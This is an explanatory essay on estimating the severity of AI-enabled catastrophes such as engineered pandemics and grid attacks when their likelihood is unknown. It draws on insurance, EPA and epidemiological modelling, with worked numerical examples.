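# Estimating how severe an AI-enabled catastrophe would be when its likelihood is unknown

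## Why severity can sometimes be modelled when likelihood cannot

A risk assessment normally combines an estimate of how bad an event would be with an estimate of how probable it is. For some of the gravest harms that AI systems might help people cause, analysts can often estimate the severity but not the probability. Two frequently discussed cases are a pandemic started with a pathogen that someone used AI to help engineer, and an attack in which someone uses AI against infrastructure such as a power grid. There is no series of past AI-enabled pandemics or blackouts from which to work out a rate, but an analyst can still suppose that one happens and calculate the deaths or the economic loss.

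The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not define the phrase and that specialists have not agreed on what it means. They find that researchers on catastrophic AI risk have become good at building scenarios but still have few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

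American insurers have long had to estimate the severity of events whose likelihood they don't know. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act obliges them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such exercise from 2024, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. Each insurer must report its likely property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims. The instructions specify a street corner and a wind direction but no probability. An assessment that estimates the harm from an event without estimating its probability is a severity-only analysis.

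*Severity* means the size of the harm if a given event happens, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. *Likelihood* means how probable an event is in a stated period, or how often analysts expect it to happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares competing definitions of *risk*. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. The Guide 51 definition is the useful one for catastrophes, and under it a severity estimate alone is not an estimate of risk.

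### The three factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the decomposition that much of the AI literature now uses:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, they split the number of attempts further into the number of people or groups who try and the number of tries each makes. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write the same product as N × P × h and apply it to both cyber and biological attacks. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an older method from commercial cybersecurity, similarly splits risk into threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude.

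The middle factor, P, is usually the product of several probabilities, because an attacker must pass several stages and failure at any of them ends the attempt. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ the chance of passing the second for someone who has passed the first, and so on, then P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. With five stages and an even chance of passing each, the attacker has about a 3% chance overall. To isolate the contribution of AI, the assessor calculates the whole product with and without AI and subtracts the second result from the first.

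In an invented example, ten attempts a year each have a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $2 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $800 million a year, of which AI accounts for $600 million. If the assessor knows only that there are between one attempt a decade and a hundred a year, and that the chance of success is between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss could be anything from $200,000 to $20 billion a year, even though the estimated damage per success is still $2 billion.

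The likelihood of a successful attack depends on how likely someone is to attempt it and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Severity is the harm a successful attack would cause. An analyst can estimate severity without knowing either of those likelihoods, because the estimate assumes that the attack has succeeded.

### A pandemic and a blackout, factor by factor

The number of attempts depends on what people want and decide to do. For biological attacks, there are almost no past attempts to count. There is much more data on cybercrime. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to a much larger estimate of global damage, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But most of the annual harm in their model comes from very many small incidents of phishing, email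 fraud and commodity malware, and the number of such incidents is poor evidence of how many groups would try to black out a region.

More attackers will also presumably try as success becomes more likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their own model leaves it out. Older risk assessments often dealt with equipment, which does not choose when to fail. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, such as a faulty valve, and gave each one a probability.

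The probability of success is partly a technical matter, so experiments can estimate some of it. According to figures collected by Anterola and colleagues, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. These frequencies were observed on a test range, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a stand-in for real attacks, not a measurement of them. The test also simulated a corporate network rather than the control system of a power grid.

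The gap is wider in biology. Existing tests mostly cover the stages where an attacker needs information. In the later stages, an attacker must prepare a working agent and release it, which requires overcoming physical obstacles and having tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. Experts in a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that tacit knowledge, uncertain data and variation between environments are among the reasons it is hard to quantify how much AI improves a person's capability in biology ("AI uplift"), or even to set a baseline for it. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the biological evidence is too limited to support a quantitative threshold.

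Harm per success can be modelled more reliably than likelihood. Once a scenario fixes how contagious a pathogen is, how often it kills and how many people it infects at the start, an epidemiologist can calculate its spread with the models used for natural outbreaks. Each case infects some number of others, and immunity and distancing reduce that number. The calculation doesn't depend on the motive of whoever released the pathogen. For a power grid, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers diagram the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, trace their connections and combine their failure rates. Economists can then trace the effects of an outage through the economy, using records of trade between industries to see which sectors need electricity and which others need what those sectors make.

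This holds only for a fixed scenario, meaning an event and its course described in enough detail for someone to model the harm. Anterola and colleagues give no value for either the number of attempts or the harm of a biological attack in general, and without a particular pathogen there is little to calculate that harm from. The attacker would choose the pathogen, the place of release, the substations to hit and perhaps how long to keep them down. A severity model does not predict these choices. The analyst has to assume them, so some of the uncertainty about the attacker remains in the choice of scenario.

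AI also affects severity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' methodology, covers nine cyber scenarios. In its results, the added risk comes from different combinations of more attackers, more attempts, greater success and more damage per attack. A severity figure from before AI can therefore be out of date, in addition to having the ordinary errors of any such model.

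### Kinds of not knowing

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) distinguishes four different states of knowledge that "the probability is unknown" can describe.

Under *known risk*, analysts can list the possible outcomes and put a probability on each. For example, an evaluator can estimate how often a chatbot answers inaccurately by asking it enough questions and counting the errors.

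Under *bounded uncertainty*, evaluators know only that the probability lies within a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who estimates a model's chance of producing inaccurate information as between 25% and 50%, rather than as 40%. From the range alone, she cannot conclude that values in the middle are more probable than those at the ends.

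*Knightian uncertainty* is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Sunstein uses the term for situations in which people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. His AI example is the chance that the technology does horrific harm within the next fifty years. He asks whether that chance is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and finds no frequency that would settle it and no evidence to support a reasoned degree of belief.

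Under *ignorance*, the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined, and they argue that AI has an unusual number in the last group. Examples are hard to give, because any catastrophe that someone can name has already been imagined. Murray and colleagues mention one that must have been in the last group until recently, in which an AI agent itself attacks self-driving vehicles with an AI worm.

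Severity-only analysis can cope with any of these except ignorance. It needs no probability, but it does need an event. (The vocabulary is not uniform. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), "ambiguity" stands for probabilities that are unknown but knowable in principle, and "uncertainty" for settings in which even the outcomes are unclear.)

### Does an unknown probability exist?

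Many economists would reject Knightian uncertainty as a separate category. They follow the statistician Leonard Savage, who treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by that person's choices. The standard way to measure it is to offer someone a choice between a prize if a given event occurs and the same prize in a lottery with a known chance of winning. The experimenter adjusts that chance until the person has no preference between the two, and the resulting chance is the person's probability for the event. Milton Friedman concluded that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

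On this view, an official who says the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic is unknowable still holds an estimate of it, which her spending decisions reveal. Suppose, with invented figures, that she would pay $1 million a year for a measure certain to prevent a $1 billion loss, but would refuse to pay $2 million. If she weighs every dollar equally, she is acting as though the annual chance of the loss were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. The objection has force because she must either fund the measure or not, and declining to state a probability only makes the one behind her decision harder to criticise.

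Sunstein accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that choices imply probabilities, including the choices his two Labradors make every day about cars and strangers, but he denies that anyone can learn about the hazard from the implied numbers. Knight was writing about objective probability, and a fact about somebody's behaviour does not supply it. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the example of a political scientist who is asked for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist can produce a figure, but nobody would think of acting on it. Although people can always extract such figures, Elster wrote, "we should not conclude that one ought rationally to act upon them".

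Sunstein adds the example of an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in a proportion that the player cannot learn. The player wins $1,000 for picking a blue ball and loses $1,000 for picking a green one, but the pick reveals nothing about the urn. In his view, assuming an even split doesn't help either, because by hypothesis the player has no more reason to believe in an even split than in any other.

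*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports that Savage himself thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory where people cannot list the future states and their consequences. This limit helps Knight's defenders less than they might hope, because it excludes ignorance but not Knightian uncertainty in Sunstein's sense, where the outcomes are known and only the probabilities are missing. Savage built his theory for that kind of problem.

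Savage's theory concerns how a consistent person acts, while Knight and Elster ask what the evidence supports, and these are to some extent different questions. Anyone who has to judge an assessment needs to know what the evidence supports, that is, whether the number would have been different if the facts had been different.

Elicited estimates on AI and biology do somewhat better on that test than the forecast for Norway. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's later exercise, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, followed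 a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Most forecasters slightly lowered their outbreak estimates when they saw the results, so forecasters do revise these estimates in light of evidence.

The estimates also converged, but this is weaker support than it looks because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial. John Maynard Keynes listed deferring to the majority among the ways people disguise the fact that they do not know. No large outbreak has yet tested the forecasts. The companion study on cyber risk includes a warning against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

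### Bounds first

Sunstein defends the idea of Knightian uncertainty but concedes that in its pure form it is "pretty rare". Regulators can often count frequencies or reason from partial evidence, and when they can't, they can usually give a range, such as between 1% and 5%. He describes a continuum on which a probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically known, while knowing only that it lies between 1% and 99% is close to knowing nothing. He insists, however, that cases of pure uncertainty do arise and that people are living with some of them now.

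Some likelihoods can be estimated better than others, so an analyst should state any defensible bounds before writing that one "cannot be estimated". An upper bound is often easier to find than a lower one. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological weapon attacks in recent years sets an upper bound. For example, if the annual chance of an attack were a constant p, the probability of fifty years without one would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 6%. A constant annual chance much above 6% would therefore be hard to reconcile with such a record.

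The 6% upper bound assumes that the chance is constant, but AI may be changing it, and the past record cannot show by how much. An assessor who believes that AI could multiply the chance by ten would have to raise the bound to nearly 60%, which rules out very little. A record with no events also gives no lower bound above zero, so any such bound has to come from other sources, such as expert judgement or evidence of groups that tried and failed.

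Conditional questions can sometimes narrow the range of estimates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to convert tests of AI capability into estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues describe this kind of work as asking how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The answer still relies on judgement, but a laboratory study could measure one of its inputs.

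Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for bands as wide as an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, because no data could justify single figures. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Risk scientists also recommend reporting the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate, so that decision-makers can tell a range based on incident records from one based on a brief discussion among a few experts.

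It is best to state what can be estimated about each factor in the likelihood separately. An assessor of a grid attack might be able to use tests on simulated networks to defend a range for the chance that an attempt succeeds, but have no basis for estimating the number of attempts. Reporting only "likelihood unknown" would then leave out the measured range for success.

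## Choosing the scenario and the unit of harm

A severity model needs a scenario. "The worst case" doesn't define one, because someone can nearly always imagine something worse, such as an attack on two cities instead of one, or a blackout that lasts a month instead of a week. Loss estimates for terrorism in the United States vary widely with the scenario. In the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers' answers about a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey, add up to about $1.5 billion in insured losses. The same report cites a modelling firm's maximum of $625 billion for attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, which is about 400 times as much.

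History does not set a maximum either. The writer Nassim Taleb coined the term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, and Carpenter and colleagues warn AI risk analysts against this belief. The analyst therefore needs a rule for when to stop making the scenario worse.

### Stopping rules

The *maximum credible event* is the largest event that experts believe could realistically occur. Engineers design dams, for example, to survive the largest earthquake that geologists think a nearby fault could produce. The approach works well for dams because the length of a fault limits the size of the earthquake. A power grid has a comparable limit, since attackers cannot cut off more customers than the grid serves. For a contagious pathogen, the only firm limit is the number of people alive, so the analyst needs other reasons to choose a lower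 maximum.

A *reasonable worst case* is the worst version of an event that planners still regard as plausible. It leaves out events they consider too improbable to prepare for. The British government has used reasonable worst cases to plan for pandemics and other emergencies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner similarly requires that the outcomes feared in worst-case reasoning be realistic.

A regulator can also prescribe the scenario. Every firm then makes the same assumptions, so their results are comparable, and no firm can improve its result by assuming a milder accident. However, the regulator may have picked the wrong accident.

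### The EPA's worst-case chemical release

Under its Risk Management Program, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires sites that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances to calculate a worst-case release. EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* defines this as the release of the largest quantity from a failed vessel or process line that results in the greatest distance to an "endpoint". An endpoint is a fixed level of danger, such as a given concentration of a toxic gas.

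The EPA also fixes most of the inputs. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces the rule on quantity, which requires the operator to take the greatest amount held in any single vessel or pipe and, for a toxic gas, to assume that all of it escapes over ten minutes. A hypothetical 50-tonne tank would release five tonnes a minute. According to SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a summary from South Carolina's environmental regulator, the operator can lower the estimate only for administrative limits on how full the tank gets and for passive protection, such as a containment wall. Alarms and shut-off valves don't count, because they need a person or a power supply to work.

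The regulation, in FindLaw's copy, also fixes the weather at a wind speed of 1.5 metres per second and atmospheric stability class F. A gas cloud disperses slowly in these still conditions. For an explosion, the calculation extends to the distance where the pressure wave has fallen to one pound per square inch.

Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* contrasts these inputs with the "credible worst-case" that engineers usually model, a full rupture of the vessel's largest pipe connection. The flow from such a rupture depends on the storage pressure, the temperature and the size of the hole. The EPA's method ignores all three, which makes it less realistic but leaves the operator little to dispute.

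The EPA ranks releases by distance, so a small tank whose gas would travel further can count as worse than a large one. Distance is a poor guide to casualties, because a cloud may drift ten kilometres over farmland or two over a town. The EPA partly corrects for this by requiring a further analysis when another process on the site could affect different people or places.

The result has legal consequences even though nobody has estimated a probability. Contra Costa Health, a county agency in California, explains that a process can enter Program 1, the lightest tier of regulation, only if no homes, schools or other "public receptors" lie within the worst-case distance. For sites in the heavier tiers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Offsite consequence analysis* also requires the operator to choose and analyze a more likely accident as an alternative scenario.

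### The Treasury's attack on "Data Center Alley"

The US Treasury has presented insurers with a hypothetical attack every year since 2017. The scenario changes each year (Federal Register, 2026), and one was a radiological car bomb in Atlanta.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 10 June 2025. Terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Insurers must assume total property damage within 100 metres of the explosion, 50% damage from 100 to 300 metres and 25% from 300 to 500 metres, and that 40% of the workers they cover in that area die. At the same time, malware that the group planted earlier helps to shut down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter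 of its service is back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week.

The Treasury asks insurers for losses under property, workers' compensation and cyber policies, excluding ransom payments, legal liability and regulatory fines. Again, it does not ask for a probability.

The answers reported by the Federal Insurance Office add up to about $14.6 billion, nearly ten times the Newark figure. Cyber policies account for about $12.9 billion of this, and the explosion's property damage and workers' claims for about $1.6 billion. If the Treasury had left out the malware and the cloud failure, the Ashburn attack would have looked about as severe as the Newark one.

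The total may combine losses that could not all come from a single attack. The Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer most, and different insurers may have chosen different providers. The total also omits small insurers, uninsured losses and liability claims. By one estimate, liability claims made up 12% of the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

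The exercise still suits its purpose of finding out who would pay. In the Ashburn scenario, the government would pay about $4.8 billion, which the Treasury would later recover through surcharges on commercial policyholders. This calculation doesn't require the probability of the attack, although an insurer would need it to set a premium.

### The likelihood inside "credible" and "plausible"

An analyst who calls a month-long blackout credible and a year-long one not credible is judging likelihood. Unless the year-long blackout is impossible, the analyst must think its probability is below some cut-off, which the word "credible" doesn't specify.

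Some modellers state how probable their severe scenarios are. Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* describes "increasingly severe but plausible" years and gives a probability for each. In any year, insured losses have a 1% chance of reaching $477 billion and a 1-in-250 chance of reaching $606 billion. Readers who find a 1% threshold too lax can use the higher figure. By contrast, the Treasury's form has a line for an insurer's largest "probable maximum loss" at a single location, but that line doesn't specify how probable the loss should be.

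The cut-off matters because the most expensive scenarios are often the least likely. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on a set of modelled cyber catastrophes. The most expensive was widespread data loss from a leading operating system provider, which would cost insurers $23.8 billion. It was also the least likely, expected less often than once in 300 years. A planner who considered only events more frequent than that would have excluded it.

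Regulators make similar judgements when they prescribe scenarios. The EPA assumes that one vessel fails, which is reasonable for accidents because separate tanks seldom burst together. But a saboteur could open several at once, so an analyst who uses an accident-planning scenario to study an attack should check for such assumptions.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues for making such judgements public. Phillips-Robins proposes that US agencies report expert estimates of the probability and size of catastrophic risks, state the uncertainty in each estimate, and explain their decisions. The proposal would also tell agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. Phillips-Robins also rejects the idea that some probabilities cannot be estimated at all, but the case for explaining decisions doesn't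 depend on that.

The analyst can record this judgement by writing down the next worse scenario and the reason for not using it. For example, the grid may have no more customers to lose, or the attack may need more people than any known group has. If the only reason is that the worse scenario seems too improbable, the analyst should give a rough cut-off, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, and say what evidence would change it. An analyst who can't defend a rough cut-off should say that the chosen scenario is an illustration and that nobody has judged how likely it is.

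### Separating the writers from the underwriters

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, hold that people can discuss such catastrophes "only in terms of stories". Carpenter and colleagues propose starting with stories and then putting numbers on them, in a procedure called "dark speculation". One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the people and AI systems involved, the order of events and the setting. A community of insurance underwriters then estimates how probable the event is over a given period and what it would cost. The first group combines these figures with estimates for past events, publishes the result and writes another story. The Treasury's exercise resembles this procedure without the probability estimate.

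In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The scenario specifies twenty contaminated cars and 5,000 passengers, so the underwriters have numbers to work from.

Keeping the underwriters separate from the scenario writers helps prevent exaggeration. Carpenter and colleagues worry that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason. Underwriters who did not help write a scenario are freer to doubt it and give it a probability near zero.

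Separating the writers from the underwriters helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers, which the formal model assumes. It improves the estimate if the underwriters reduce the probability fast enough as the stories become more exaggerated. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are themselves too anxious, in which case an analyst who had never speculated could come closer to the truth.

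Adding detail to a story makes its harm easier to estimate but the story less probable, because every detail has to come true. Yet the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Separating the underwriters from the writers doesn't prevent this mistake, since the underwriters read the same story. The writers can reduce the problem by stating what class of events the story represents, such as any radiological bomb in a large American city, and asking for the probability of the whole class.

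The mathematics compares this procedure with doing nothing. If catastrophes of some imagined type arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ each, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices this type of catastrophe with probability π, and so on average underestimates the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

As a hypothetical example, a $40 billion event that happens once in 200 years has an expected cost of $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the event would, on average, leave $150 million of that annual cost out of the estimate.

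The model measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true loss, and assumes their errors about cost average out to zero. If underwriters consistently set losses too high, the excess would appear in the model as losses the other analyst had missed. The result therefore shows what people lose by ignoring a scenario that someone else has estimated well, but it isn't evidence that underwriters can estimate AI catastrophes well. The paper doesn't test the procedure, and Carpenter and colleagues say trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

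They also note that the model treats attacks as independent, while real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method. They add that malicious readers might learn from the stories, and they warn regulators against adopting the most restrictive response just because an exercise has produced a story about the end of the world.

### Deaths, injuries or money

The severity of a scenario also depends on what the analyst counts. Phillips-Robins reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and cites a scholar who would exclude a disaster that killed ten thousand. By that standard, a regional blackout would almost never qualify, whatever it cost. Measuring insured losses instead gives little weight to deaths. In the Ashburn exercise, a worker's death adds only what a workers' compensation policy would pay.

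To combine deaths with economic losses, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies have recently used somewhat higher values.

The dollar value per death is estimated from small risks, so applying it to very large death tolls is doubtful. Ten million deaths at $10 million each come to $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, and nobody could pay that much to prevent the deaths. The value also tends to rise with income, so an analyst who used local values would rate the same outbreak as less severe in a poorer country. Injuries need their own conversion rate, and a plain count of deaths ignores them, including any lasting disability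 among survivors.

### One event or a year

A severity-only analysis can give the harm per event but not the harm per year, which also depends on how often events happen.

Published annual losses are easy to confuse with losses from a single event. Insurance Edge's *Verisk Launches Cat Risk Report 2026* (2026) puts estimates of insured catastrophe losses in 2025 at $107 billion to $129 billion, a range that covers all perils over the year rather than one event. The $14.6 billion figure for the Ashburn attack is much smaller, but that loss would come from a single attack.

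The analyst also has to define what counts as one event. The Treasury tells insurers to treat the explosion and the malware as a single event, because deductibles and policy limits depend on the number of events. An analyst assessing a hacking campaign against ten utilities should likewise say whether it counts as one event or ten.

### Total harm or the part that AI adds

A hospital planner needs to know the total harm, whatever caused it, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much harm the model would add. Estimating the added harm requires a *counterfactual baseline*, an account of what would have happened if attackers had only had other resources, such as textbooks, search engines and older AI systems.

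Severity alone can be a misleading measure of how much harm AI adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful grid attack does $10 billion of damage without AI and $12 billion with it. By severity alone, AI adds $2 billion. But if AI also raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 5%, the expected loss per attempt rises from $100 million to $600 million, and AI accounts for five-sixths of the higher figure. An AI system that only made attacks more likely to succeed would add nothing to severity, yet it could be responsible for most of the expected harm. Analysts who estimate only severity should therefore state whether they are comparing the attack with a smaller attack or with no attack.

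### When the unit reverses the ranking

The numbers in this example are invented. An outbreak kills 2,000 people and causes $5 billion in economic losses. Without AI, it would have killed 1,500 people and caused $4 billion in losses. A blackout kills 100 people and causes $20 billion in losses. Without AI, it would have killed 20 people and caused $4 billion in losses.

| Measure | Outbreak | Blackout | Worse event |
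|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 | 100 | Outbreak |
| Economic loss | $5 billion | $20 billion | Blackout |
| Both, at $10 million a death | $25 billion | $21 billion | Outbreak |
| Both, at $5 million a death | $15 billion | $20.5 billion | Blackout |
| Part added by AI, at $10 million a death | $6 billion | $16.8 billion | Blackout |

The ranking by total harm changes when each death is valued at about $7.9 million. An analyst who reported only the combined figure at $10 million a death would hide how close that value is to the point where the ranking changes. It is better to report deaths and economic losses separately and state the value at which the ranking changes, so that readers who value a life differently can see whether their ranking would differ.

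## Modelling deaths from an engineered pandemic

Once an analyst has fixed a scenario and chosen deaths as the unit, the calculation for an engineered pandemic is the same one that epidemiologists use for a natural pandemic:

deaths = population × share of people ever infected × infection fatality rate

The *infection fatality rate* is the share of all infected people who die. The better-known *case fatality rate* is the share of diagnosed patients who die. It is usually higher because doctors never see many mild infections, so applying it to everyone infected will overstate deaths. Estimating deaths also requires the share of people ever infected, which has to come from a model of how the disease spreads.

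### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The simplest standard model sorts people into three groups: the susceptible, who can still catch the disease; the infected, who can pass it on; and the recovered, who can do neither. (The last group also includes the dead.) If S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, three equations describe how they change over time:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

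dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the daily rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The *basic reproduction number*, R0 = β/γ, is the average number of people that one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. If β is 0.5 and an infection lasts five days on average, R0 is 2.5.

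If R0 is below one, the outbreak dies out. If it is above one, cases grow until enough people are immune that each infected person infects only one other. With an R0 of 2.5, that happens when 60% of people have caught the disease. Cases then start to fall, but many more people will catch the disease because so many are still infectious.

To find the total, divide the first equation by the third. The result, dS/dR = −R0·S, means that the susceptible share shrinks exponentially as the recovered share grows. At the end nobody is infected. If z is the share of people who ever caught the disease, then R = z and S = 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

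z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Repeated substitution solves the equation. For an R0 of 2.5, substituting a first guess of 0.9 into the right-hand side gives 0.895, substituting 0.895 gives 0.893, and the answer settles at about 0.89.

The equation does not account for how fast a disease spreads. If nobody responds, a disease that spreads around the world in three months infects as many people as one with the same R0 that takes three years.

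### An illustrative uncontrolled pandemic

The inputs in this example are invented. A pathogen spreads among 8.2 billion people with no immunity. There is no vaccine, and people keep meeting one another as usual.

| R0 | Share ever infected | Deaths at 0.1% fatality | Deaths at 1% fatality | Deaths at 10% fatality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 5 million | 48 million | 480 million |
| 2.5 | 89% | 7 million | 73 million | 730 million |
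| 4 | 98% | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |

Deaths rise in proportion to the fatality rate, but increases in R0 have less effect the higher it gets. At an R0 of 2.5, the pathogen infects 89% of people, so even an infinitely contagious one could cause only about 12% more deaths.

The contrast in the table is a little too large, because its fatality rates span a factor of 100 and its values of R0 a factor of less than three. Raising each input by 10% is a fairer comparison. A 10% higher fatality rate always adds 10% to the deaths, while a 10% higher R0 adds about 3% if R0 starts at 2.5 and about 15% if it starts at 1.5. The effect is larger still when R0 is closer to one. An R0 of 1.1 leads to infections in 18% of people, and an R0 of 1.2 in 31%. It is therefore more important to estimate the fatality rate accurately for a very contagious pathogen, and R0 for a barely contagious one.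 The fatality rate is also likely to have a much wider range than R0 for a pathogen that does not yet exist.

### Countermeasures and changes in behaviour

If distancing halves transmission for as long as the epidemic lasts and the fatality rate stays at 1%, a pathogen with an R0 of 1.5 dies out. One with an R0 of 2.5 infects 37% of people and kills about 30 million, and one with an R0 of 4 infects 80% and kills about 65 million. Contagiousness therefore affects the death toll much more when people distance. Raising R0 from 2.5 to 4 adds 35 million deaths, compared with 7 million without any response.

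Temporary measures do less, because the epidemic resumes among those who have not had the disease if people return to normal before there is a vaccine and the pathogen is still circulating. With an R0 of 2.5, at least 60% of people must become immune before cases stop growing, so even perfectly timed distancing could not bring deaths below about 49 million. A vaccine could. If 40% of people had full protection in advance, about 35% of the population would catch the disease and 29 million would die.

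Treatment directly lowers the fatality rate, so a shortage of treatment raises it. In the simple model, about 6% of people are infected at the peak with an R0 of 1.5, and about 23% with an R0 of 2.5. No hospital system could care for that many at once. A higher R0 can therefore increase deaths by raising the fatality rate, an effect that a calculation with a fixed fatality rate misses. For the same reason, slowing an epidemic can save lives even if the same number of people eventually catch the disease.

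People also change their behaviour without being told to, and presumably do so more when a disease is more frightening, so a tenfold rise in the fatality rate might cause less than a tenfold rise in deaths. The table's figure of 730 million deaths assumes that nobody reacts to a disease that kills one in ten of the people it infects, which is implausible.

### Gryphon Scientific's analysis

The most detailed published attempt to apply such models to altered pathogens is Gryphon Scientific's 2016 risk and benefit analysis of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger traits. The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon, a policy-analysis firm, after the White House paused federal funding for some of this research in 2014. The draft ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

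Gryphon treated the risk from accidents as the product of three factors: the probability that someone outside containment becomes infected, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it spreads worldwide. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a progress update by Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), describes a separate model for each factor.

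For the first factor, they drew fault trees, which are diagrams of the mistakes and equipment failures that could combine to cause an infection. They then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and collect the results.

For the second, they used a *branching process*, in which each case produces a random number of new cases. R0 is the average of that number, and k describes how much infectiousness varies from person to person. When k is low, most people infect nobody and a few infect many. The susceptible-infected-recovered model omits this randomness, so any pathogen with an R0 above one causes an epidemic in it. In a branching process, many outbreaks die out even when R0 is above one. With an R0 of 2.5, a single case starts a lasting outbreak about 89% of the time if everyone is equally infectious, but only about 14% of the time if k is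 0.1.

An analyst therefore has to say which event the severity figure assumes. In the illustrative case above, 73 million people die if the pandemic takes off. If the assumed event is instead a single infection and k is 0.1, almost nobody dies in most cases, so the average death toll is about 10 million.

To model worldwide spread, Gryphon used a government influenza model that adds a fourth group to the usual three: people who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious. The model also includes data on age, household size, classroom size and vaccination, and Gryphon ran it for several regions of the world. Gryphon checked the model on seasonal flu, and the best guess was 40,000 deaths, which Casagrande and colleagues say historical data support.

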